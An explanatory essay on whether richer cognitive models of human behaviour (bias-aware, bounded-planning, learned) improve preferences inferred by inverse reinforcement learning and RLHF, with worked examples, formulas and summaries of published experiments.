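# Do richer cognitive models of humans improve inferred preferences?

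## Why inferring a preference requires a model of the person choosing

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists have fitted models to choice data for this purpose since the 1970s. AI researchers took up the problem around 2000 because, for many tasks worth giving to a machine, nobody can write down a formula that scores how well the machine has done. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and borrow the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Watching people cook and inferring what they were trying to make is easier than defining a good scrambled egg in code.

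People misjudge things, run out of time and give in to temptation, so their actions are an unreliable guide to what they want. Any method that infers preferences from actions has to assume something about how preferences lead to actions. That assumption is the human model, a probability distribution over what a person with given preferences will do. The standard human model treats every mistake as random error, which decades of work in psychology contradict, and researchers have proposed several richer models. It is much less clear whether these models improve inferred preferences than whether they describe people better. Using them also conflicts with some other AI safety proposals, which would keep detailed models of people out of AI systems altogether, however useful those models might be for inference.

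### Rewards, planners and observers

Most research describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the person, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action (the "Markov" property). A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. One can then calculate Q(s,a), the total discounted reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

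Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behavior, whereas reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines IRL as finding the reward that best explains a record of someone's actions, given a Markov decision process (MDP) with the reward missing. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

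A planner is the procedure by which a person turns a reward into behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, write it as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. A rational planner always returns the policy with the highest expected reward, while an irrational one returns a policy with lower expected reward for at least one reward. An observer who sees a sample of the planner's output needs some model of the planner to infer the reward.

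Assuming perfect rationality does not fully solve this either. As Arora and Doshi note, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Researchers call this a problem of identifiability, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward function.

### The standard model of a person

The usual way to allow for mistakes is the Boltzmann-rational model:

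P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

The person is exponentially more likely to choose better actions, so small mistakes are common and large ones are rare. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action.

Economists reach the same formula by a different route. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, the person always picks the best option, but the choices look random because the observer sees only part of what the person sees. The "error" in the formula therefore represents what the observer doesn't know, rather than the person's mistakes. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of healthcare, where the data may omit something the decision-maker knew at the time.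 A sound decision then looks like a mistake, and the inferred reward is misleading.

When the data are choices between two options, the Boltzmann-rational model takes the Bradley–Terry form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

The Bradley–Terry model is the usual model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that turned language models into assistants. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations. They then fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, and finally train the language model to score well on that reward while keeping it close to the fine-tuned model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model but keep the Bradley–Terry assumption. One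 known fault of this assumption is that it rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which people sometimes have.

RLHF papers often leave out the rationality parameter β, because doubling β and halving every reward gives the same choice probabilities. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that in IRL, if a person is more or less random than the observer assumes, the observer recovers a rescaled version of the reward. The observer therefore can't distinguish someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully.

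Many methods treat the inference itself as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The last term is the prior, which is what the observer believed about the person's reward before seeing the behaviour. The middle term is the human model. Everything the observer learns from the behaviour depends on this model, so the same behaviour can be evidence for different rewards under different models.

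### A snack and a meal

Suppose a person can take a snack at once or walk three steps to a meal. The snack is worth 2, and the person takes it in 80% of cases, which is odds of 4 to 1. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 and no discounting, exp(2 − m) = 4, where m is the value of the meal. Then 2 − m = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the meal is worth about 0.61 and the person prefers the snack.

Now suppose the person halves the value of anything for each step of delay. Three steps cut the meal to an eighth of its value, so 0.61 is what the meal seems worth at the moment of choosing. Once on the table, it is worth eight times that, or about 4.9. On this account, the person likes the meal more than twice as much as the snack but usually fails to walk to it.

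Both accounts predict the 80% exactly, so observing more choices from the same spot could not favour one over the other. But if the meal is right beside the snack, the first account predicts that the person will take the meal 20% of the time, and the second predicts 95%. An assistant choosing between the two would therefore bring the snack under the first account and the meal under the second.

The assumed β moves the answer as well. For the same 80% of snack choices, the implied value of the meal is:

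| Human model | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | −0.77 | 0.61 | 1.31 |
| Value halves with each step | −6.2 | 4.9 | 10.5 |

With halving, the meal beats the snack only if β is above about 0.79, so the reversal depends on assumptions about both discounting and noise. The noise also makes it possible to estimate the size of the gap. If the person had taken the snack every time, the choices would have revealed the order of the two options but not the size of the gap between them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* excludes perfectly consistent choosers from its theory for a related reason.

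In the Bayesian version, the strength of the evidence depends on the observer's model of the person. Suppose an observer with β = 1 thinks the meal is equally likely to be worth 0.61 or 4.9, and sees the person take the snack once. If the observer assumes no discounting, that choice has probability 0.80 if the meal is worth 0.61 and 0.05 if it is worth 4.9, so the observer becomes 94% confident that the person prefers the snack. If the observer assumes halving, the two probabilities are 0.87 and 0.80, and confidence rises only from 50% to 52%, so most of the confidence gained in the first case came from assuming no discounting.

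A person who discounts steeply may simply want things soon, in which case taking the snack is no mistake and the second account has not uncovered a real preference hidden by a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone is not enough to tell which description is right if the planner may be anything.

### Four families of human model

The Boltzmann-rational model is the simplest candidate. It has one parameter, and it puts every departure from the best action down to chance.

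Bias-aware models also include a specific kind of systematic error. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer preferences jointly with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward d steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means a steeper decline.

In bounded-planning models, mistakes come from limited search, attention or computation. If the person in the example looks only two steps ahead, they don't consider the meal when choosing snacks, so those choices carry no information about how much they would enjoy the meal.

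The form of a learned human model comes from behavioural data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) train a neural network to model the human planner, without specifying a particular bias in advance.

The four families overlap. Chan and colleagues simulate short-sightedness as one of several irrationalities, whereas Shah and colleagues use it to represent a limit on computation. The usual versions of all four families also describe some people badly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists several earlier attempts to model human error and notes that they all assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed, which is wrong for anyone still learning the task.

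### Three measures of success

Studies that report one human model "outperforms" another use different measures. Some measure how often the model correctly predicts the person's next action. Others measure preference recovery, which is how close the inferred reward comes to the true one. Still others have an agent plan with the inferred reward and measure the return, which is how much of the true reward the agent obtains. These measures are easy to confuse, and their results can differ greatly.

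Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model could predict each time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

An appendix to the experiments by Shah and colleagues, who simulated people moving around small grid mazes, shows that a method can predict behaviour well and still infer a poor reward. For a simulated person who acted optimally, the best predictor was a neural network that learned planner and reward together from scratch. It predicted 72.4% of moves in new mazes, but an agent that planned with its inferred reward earned only 2.6% of the reward available. A method that assumed a near-rational planner and calculated its plans exactly predicted only 25.7% of moves, the worst of the eight methods, yet its inferred reward earned 98.1%. Part of the gap in accuracy is an artefact, because a maze often offers several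 equally good moves and a method loses accuracy for picking a different one. This helps explain the second method's low accuracy, but not why the network's reward was so poor. The network had found a combination of planner and reward that reproduced most of the moves, but the reward was almost useless to an agent that tried to maximise it.

Recovery and return can part company too. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant changes its distance from the truth and leaves the best policy untouched, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere may lead to very different behaviour. Arora and Doshi therefore prefer to compare values: how much true reward the learned policy gives up relative to the person's own. In a simulated driving task, Chan and colleagues reported both kinds of measure for drivers who planned three, five or seven steps ahead:

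| Driver's planning horizon | Similarity of inferred to true reward (1 = same direction) | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The inferred reward closest to the true one did not produce the best driving, and a reward that pointed largely in the wrong direction still achieved 86% of the normalised return. When a task tolerates errors in the reward, a poor inference can therefore look decent if it is judged by return.

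The two measures are often correlated. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) found that a small distance from the true reward predicted high return in a maze task, including in a variant of the maze that the reward learner had never seen. However, judging a reward by the behaviour of the policy trained alongside it can be misleading. In the same experiments, two versions of a popular IRL method produced rewards about ten times further from the truth than the better methods did. The policies trained alongside those rewards performed reasonably in the original maze, but new policies trained on the same rewards did poorly.

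How much weight each measure deserves depends on the purpose. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts an "inference culture", whose task is to understand the world, with a "control culture", whose task is to act in it. An economist who wants to know what people value needs recovery, while an engineer may need only return, if it is measured in situations unlike the training data. Prediction is the weakest evidence of the three for an AI system meant to serve people in new circumstances, because a system can predict well by imitating people without inferring any reward.

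### The missing ground truth

Prediction is also the only one of the three that researchers can measure directly on real people. The other two require the true reward, which nobody knows for a real person. Asking people what they want does not solve this problem. Chan and colleagues imagine an experiment that collects such reports along with people's behaviour. The experimenters would still have to assume which biases affected the reports, and they could not tell from the data if they had assumed wrongly.

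Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted a bounded-planning model to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. Compared with a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight, the model raised accuracy in predicting actions from 0.549 to 0.647 in the first task and from 0.629 to 0.718 in the second. Plain imitation, which uses no reward, predicted best, at 0.689 and 0.794. The researchers could only compare the rewards inferred by the two methods with each other. The correlations were about 0.75 and 0.86, nearly as high as between repeated runs of a single method. The richer planner therefore changed the predicted behaviour considerably but the inferred rewards rather little, and the comparison can't show which rewards were closer to what the participants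 wanted. The games' scoring rules don't settle this either, because a player may care about things other than the score.

Most researchers who want to measure recovery therefore simulate people. They write a program with a known reward and a known bias, generate behaviour from it, infer a reward from that behaviour and compare it with the known one. This gives exact answers and as much data as they need. Shah and colleagues, for example, used 8,000 demonstrations in each experiment. The drawback is that the experimenter writes both the simulated person and the candidate models of that person, so the correct model can be among the candidates. For real people it probably never is, because they show a mixture of biases, as Chan and colleagues say, including some that nobody has discovered yet. A simulation can establish that a certain human model would help if people erred in a certain way,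 but not that people do err that way.

Researchers can also teach real people a reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game scored in dollars: 50 for reaching the destination, minus 50 for hitting a sheep, and a small cost for each move. The volunteers then compared pairs of short routes, and the final dataset held 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because the researchers had set the reward, they could check how well each method recovered good behaviour from real human judgements. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also teaches its subjects the reward and hides it from the learning algorithm.

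Assigning subjects a goal is probably the best compromise available, but they are then judging by a goal the experimenters gave them an hour earlier, in a task simple enough to teach. Knox and colleagues also dropped people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting the sheep. That is reasonable if those people had misunderstood the game, but it removes the subjects whose choices strayed furthest from the assigned reward, and outside the laboratory there is no assigned reward to filter by. Applying such results to what people already want requires assuming that they pursue their own goals, and make mistakes about them, in much the same way as they do with assigned ones.

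## The case for a simple model: people choose well, with random error

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of someone choosing A over B do not depend on what other options are available. If so, each option has a positive weight, and people choose it with probability proportional to that weight. Writing each weight as exp(βR) gives the Boltzmann-rational model. The economist Daniel McFadden drew on Luce and other psychologists to build a practical version for economic data, as he recalls in Access Magazine. The random error in each option's appeal follows a Gumbel distribution, which *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) describes as close to the normal distribution but with slightly heavier tails, so that odd choices are a little more common.

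Luce's rule has a known weakness with near-duplicate options. Suppose a driver takes the motorway half the time and otherwise picks at random between two almost identical back roads. Each back road gets a quarter of the trips, so the rule assigns the motorway a higher reward than either, even if the driver likes all three roads equally.

### The maximum-entropy argument

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) justifies the model differently. It describes each route by features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumes that the route's reward is a weighted sum of them. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average features of the routes that drivers took. The paper chooses the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Any other choice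 would favour some routes without support from the data. This makes the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its reward.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, applied the argument to a person who settles for good enough. Suppose an observer knows only that the person falls short of the best available reward by ε on average. The observer then looks for the choice probabilities p(c) that maximise

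−Σ p(c) log p(c), subject to Σ p(c) = 1 and Σ p(c)r(c) = r_max − ε

Setting the derivative for each p(c) to zero gives log p(c) = βr(c) + constant, so p(c) ∝ exp(βr(c)). β is the multiplier on the second constraint, and it falls as ε rises. If two options are worth 0 and 1 and the person loses 0.2 on average, they pick the better one 80% of the time, so β is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Maximum entropy also has a worst-case guarantee, explained in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). If an adversary could pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, the maximum-entropy distribution would minimise the expected log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what actually happens. This guarantee covers predictions, not the inferred reward. The argument also depends on the observer knowing little about how people err. If the observer knows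 that people err towards immediate rewards, that adds a constraint, and maximising entropy then produces a different model. Maximum entropy therefore supports random error as a default when the observer knows little, but gives much weaker support for it as a description of people.

### Computation and single mistakes

The model is also easy to fit. When each action has only one possible outcome, Ziebart and colleagues' fitting problem is convex, so gradient methods can't get stuck at a poor local solution. The gradient is the observed feature counts minus the counts that the current reward predicts. If drivers use more motorway than predicted, the weight on motorway goes up. The algorithm computes the predicted counts with one backward and one forward pass through the road network, so it doesn't have to list every route.

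Ziebart and colleagues applied this to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The figure was 72.4% for the fastest route and 75.3% for a method that looks for a reward under which the observed routes score well above the alternatives. A model that treated each turn, rather than each whole route, as a Boltzmann-rational choice reached 77.3%. The gains in prediction are modest, but the method also comes with a guarantee about return. If the reward really is a weighted sum of the features, a fitted policy that matches the drivers' feature counts earns as much reward as they did, whatever their true weights. It therefore also loses as much reward as the drivers lost through their mistakes.

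The rival method struggles when people make mistakes, because there may be no reward that makes imperfect behaviour look best. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, every action has a nonzero probability, so a single mistake has a limited effect on the inference. Suppose an observer knows that A and B differ in value by 1, but not which is better, and that β = 1. Each choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by e, about 2.7. A mistaken choice of B divides the odds by e, and the next choice of A restores them. An observer who assumed perfect rationality would permanently rule out that A is better after one mistaken choice of B.

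### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues showed that the same formula covers most of the ways people reveal what they want. The observer has to specify which options the person had and which robot behaviour each option stands for. The probability that the person chooses an option is then proportional to exp(β × the reward of the behaviour it stands for).

| Feedback | Options the person had | What each option stands for |
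|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths shown | The path itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have taken | The path itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Switch off or do nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |

The observer combines several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still uses this scheme, for six kinds of feedback. A richer human model would take more work to apply to several kinds of feedback, because someone who models short-sighted demonstrators must also decide how short-sightedness affects which of two videos a person prefers, or when that person presses the off switch.

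The observer can still be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations with randomly chosen sets of options, the median loss from such errors was zero, but a few cases led to very large losses. The worst occurred when the person's choice was, under their true reward, the worst of the options the robot assumed they had, so the robot updated towards the opposite reward. Richer models of the chooser have this problem too, since they also need a list of options.

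### A test with people who were teaching

People may behave differently if they know that someone is learning from them. If grass is safe to walk on, a person who is just trying to reach a goal will walk on either grass or pavement, while a person who is teaching will choose the grass to show that it is safe. In theory, a robot that assumes the person is teaching can learn more from the same demonstration. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which is safer for a robot to assume when it doesn't know whether the person is teaching or just pursuing the goal.

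The data came from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents per point. One group earned money only for its own points. The experimenters told the other group that a second person would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive the second person's points as a bonus.

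Two simulated robots then guessed which of the eight rewards was true. The "literal" robot assumed that participants were Boltzmann-rational. The "pedagogic" robot assumed that they also valued raising the literal robot's belief in the true reward. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot even with people who were teaching, though that difference was not statistically significant.

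The pedagogic model was a serious competitor, with settings fitted to human demonstrations. In simulations where people followed it exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one. Real people followed it less closely. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were not teaching, while the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that 70% share, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead after a ten-point fall. A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either alone, but using it in the pedagogic robot did not improve the robot's guesses.

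Milli and Dragan also constructed an example in which the model that better predicts behavior is worse for inferring rewards. It gives the data four times the likelihood that the other model does, yet puts less probability on the true rewards. This happens because the observer assumes that two rewards are equally common when one is twice as common in the data, and the poorer predictor happens to offset that error. With the right prior, the better predictor would also give the better inference. But real observers rarely have the right prior, so improving only the model of human behavior can make the inferred rewards less accurate.

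They proved that this ranking holds for any task in which the person and the robot share a payoff. A robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal person never does worse than one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher. The proof assumes that teaching doesn't hurt when the robot is literal. That is reasonable, because people who teach depart from the simple model for the observer's benefit. Temptation and false beliefs don't arise for the observer's benefit, so the theorem gives no reason to think that ignoring them is equally safe.

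### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

The simplest way to enrich the model is to measure β. Researchers often set it to 1 for every type of feedback, although people usually find it easier to pick the better of two paths than to demonstrate a good one. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave simulated people four known rewards, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that made this feedback most likely. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five further pieces of feedback.

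When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than β = 1 if the people made many mistakes. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a choice is worse than the best option by Δ, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−βΔ). For Δ = 2, this limit is 0.14 at β = 1 but 0.00005 at β = 5, so an observer who sets β too high may rule out the true reward after one mistake. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any β. In a separate test with four levels of β, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that slightly underestimating β was better than overestimating it.

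A wrong β only rescales the reward if the observer considers the rescaled reward possible. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relies on rescaling in a recent defence of the model. It argues that if some nearby reward explains the person's behaviour, the learned reward transfers to new settings about as well as the person's own behaviour does, given enough data. Ghosal and colleagues' observer had a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards and very little data, so their result need not conflict with this argument. Combining kinds of feedback further limits the freedom to rescale, since one reward must fit them all. An observer who overestimates the reliability of demonstrations relative to comparisons will let careless demonstrations outweigh careful comparisons.

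Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped when people were short-sighted or focused on the most intense moments, but not when they were optimistic. An observer who knew the exact bias often did much better than one who fitted β. The best β for short-sighted people was similar whatever their reward, so a value measured on known rewards also worked for unknown ones. It varied more for optimists. Even with a stable β and a close fit, inference could fail when people were extremely short-sighted, because many different rewards explained their behaviour about equally well.

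In a study with seven real people, slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations and did not worsen inference from comparisons, which people got nearly right. It helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit is. The method also needs people who will pursue an assigned reward during calibration.

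Recent work makes β even more specific. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own β, because a demonstrator may attend to some features and neglect others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lowers β for individual comparisons that a language model flags as probably biased.

### Hard problems and repeated mistakes

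The standard objection to the model is that it makes an action's probability depend on how good the action is, but not on how hard that is to work out. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes for the blue one when the route to the orange one is harder to find. If the best routes are equally long whether the search is easy or hard, the Boltzmann-rational model has to give the same probabilities in both cases. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* similarly objects that a learner could be perfectly Boltzmann-rational only by estimating the value of every action perfectly. The paper also illustrates why theorists keep the assumption. With it, the paper bounds the error in the inferred reward by how often the learner visited each state. Assuming only that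 the learner's average shortfall vanishes over time, it can in general identify only the preferred action in each state.

The model also treats repeated mistakes as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who takes route A four days running although route B is better. If the observer treats the reward as known, the model still predicts route B on the fifth day. An observer who is inferring the reward will instead conclude that the commuter likes route A.

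Ten repeats of the same choice can overturn a strong and correct belief about what a person prefers. Suppose a person values a meal at 1 more than a snack but gives in to the snack every day. An observer assumes β = 1, ignores temptation, and starts out 99% sure that the meal is worth 1 more, with a 1% chance that the snack is. Each snack choice multiplies the odds in the snack's favour by e, so ten choices multiply them by about 22,000. The observer's probability that the snack is worth more rises to 2.7% after one choice, 60% after five, and 99.6% after ten. If all ten choices came from a single habit, they would provide no more evidence than one choice, and the probability should still be 2.7%.

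A lower β only delays the error. At β = 0.1, ten snacks count for as much as one did before, but after a hundred snacks the observer is again 99.6% sure of the wrong preference. To prevent this, β would have to shrink in proportion to the number of repeats, which would also weaken the evidence from choices that did reflect the person's preferences. Calibration may not help either. If the person gives in just as reliably during calibration, the best non-negative β is zero and the observer learns nothing. If the temptation is absent during calibration, the fitted β will be high and the observer will reach the false conclusion sooner. In some simulations of biased people, inference with this model gave worse results than no inference.

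Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy is to apply the exponential formula to whole policies, which models the person as choosing one way of behaving and sticking to it. In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together, this predicted people far better than the standard model and about as well as an imitation model trained on much more data. These tests measured prediction and collaboration using a reward the researchers supplied, so they don't show whether the change would improve inferred rewards.

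## The case for modelling named biases

Many human mistakes are systematic. People overvalue immediate rewards, misjudge how machines will respond to their actions, and overestimate small risks. An observer who knows about such an error can include it in the human model, so that its effects aren't mistaken for preferences. For example, the observer could attribute someone's daily snacking to the pull of immediate rewards without concluding that the person prefers to snack.

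### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues began with hyperbolic discounting, which can make people abandon their own plans. With k = 1 and delay counted in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

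What someone does about this depends on whether they see it coming. A naive discounter assumes that their future self will rank the options as they do today. A sophisticated discounter predicts the change of mind and plans around it. Both are more likely to choose actions with higher expected utility, as in the Boltzmann-rational model, where the expected utility of action a in state s at delay d is

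EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Here a′ is the action the person expects to take next. The naive discounter predicts a′ by measuring delays from today, while the sophisticated discounter measures them from the time of each future choice.

Suppose that k = 1, a doughnut is worth 4 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. One doughnut shop is three steps away. The short route to the café takes six steps and passes a second doughnut shop after four. A longer route takes eight steps and avoids the second shop. At the start, the café is worth 10/7, or 1.43, by the short route and the nearest doughnut is worth 1, so a naive discounter takes the short route to the café. At the door of the second shop, a doughnut is worth 4 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 3.33, so the naive discounter goes in. A sophisticated discounter knows at the start that the short route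 would end in a doughnut, worth 0.8 from there, and so takes the long route, by which the café is worth 1.11.

An observer who sees someone walk to the second doughnut shop can infer a range for the café's value to that person. If k = 1 and there is no random error, the café must be worth more than 7, or the person would have gone to the nearer shop, and less than 12, or they would have walked on. At k = 0.5 the range narrows to between 6.4 and 8. The path is also evidence about k, because no value fits if k is positive but below 1/6. Repeated snack choices from one spot could not separate discounting from preference, but this path shows how the person ranks the same options at two distances.

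Evans and colleagues also allow for people having false beliefs about the world. Suppose the long route passes a noodle shop that has closed. Someone who takes that route may be avoiding doughnuts, or may want noodles and not know the shop has closed. The observer uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each combination of utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type of discounter is, given the observed path. The observer can then infer that the person values noodles highly, but only in combinations where the person believed the shop was open.

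In another example, a person ended up at a doughnut shop on two trips and at the café on one. The observer that allowed for time inconsistency gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. An observer that left it out inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to explain the café trip as noise.

### The comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same paths. In one experiment, 120 people first saw two trips that suggested a preference for the café, and learned that the walker knew the area. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the naive path, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the sophisticated one. Another 71 people, without this background, wrote their own explanations. Their three most common kinds of explanation also scored highest in the model. False beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked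 above time inconsistency in both people's explanations and the model's scores. Time inconsistency produces these paths only for a narrow range of utilities.

In the three-trip example, 54% of 50 people thought the walker preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. But that is a split of 27 to 23, hardly distinguishable from an even one. The people were interpreting drawings of an invented walker, so there was no true preference for them to get right or wrong. The agreement shows that the model's inferences about temptation roughly match people's. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

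### Misjudging how a system responds

People can also fail to get what they want because they are wrong about what their actions do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that people act almost optimally given their beliefs about what each action does. The researchers first observe a person attempting tasks with known rewards and infer the beliefs that would make the person's actions sensible. They then hold those beliefs fixed and infer what the person wants in new tasks.

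One known task is not enough, because the observer could explain any behaviour on it by supposing that the person thinks every action leads straight to the goal. Using several tasks with different goals rules this out. In simulation, Reddy and colleagues scrambled the direction buttons of a person navigating a seven-by-seven grid. Standard IRL, which assumed that the person knew what the buttons did, failed to learn a useful reward. When given the beliefs estimated in the first stage, IRL learned an accurate reward. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, so the known rewards contributed a good deal to the two-stage method's accuracy.

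Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, and their play best fit a game that ran more slowly than the real one. The assistance program used this estimate of the game's speed to work out where each player was trying to go next, then chose the action that would get there under the real physics. Success rates rose and crash rates fell, both with p < 0.0001. Agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

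This is good evidence that the model helped people, but the experiment inferred only their next intended position and did not test whether the model recovers a real person's reward. It also does not establish that the players held a false belief, since someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly might play in much the same way. The difference may not matter for assistance, but a model of slow reactions could lead to different inferences in a game that rewards planning over speed.

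### Attitudes to risk

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) had ten people follow an erratic car in a driving simulator. Every 1.5 seconds the car ahead held steady, sped up or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. A standard model assumes drivers minimise their expected cost under these probabilities. The risk-sensitive model assigns each driver a set of possible probabilities and assumes they judge a plan by its highest expected cost across that set. If the set contains only the true probabilities, the two models are the same. A larger set makes the modelled driver more cautious.

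After a minute of training data, the risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better than the standard model for all ten drivers, by between 3% and 22%. The gains were largest for the cautious drivers. Singh and colleagues also published the cost weights that each model inferred for two of these drivers:

| What the driver wants to avoid | Driver A, standard | Driver A, risk-sensitive | Driver B, standard | Driver B, risk-sensitive |
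|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting too close | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Falling behind | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Mismatched speed | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Jerky acceleration | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For driver A, the risk-sensitive model cut the error in predicted distance by 22% but barely changed the inferred preferences. For driver B, it cut the error by only 13%, but the driver's inferred main concern changed from matching the other car's speed to keeping up with it. The gain in prediction was therefore a poor guide to how much the inferred preferences would change. Nobody knows the drivers' true weights, so the experiment can't show which model's inferred weights are closer to them. It is also unclear whether driver A was biased. According to the model, this driver estimated the chance of braking at between about 50% and 85%, when it was actually 30%, but the participants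 had not been told the probabilities and had little time to learn them.

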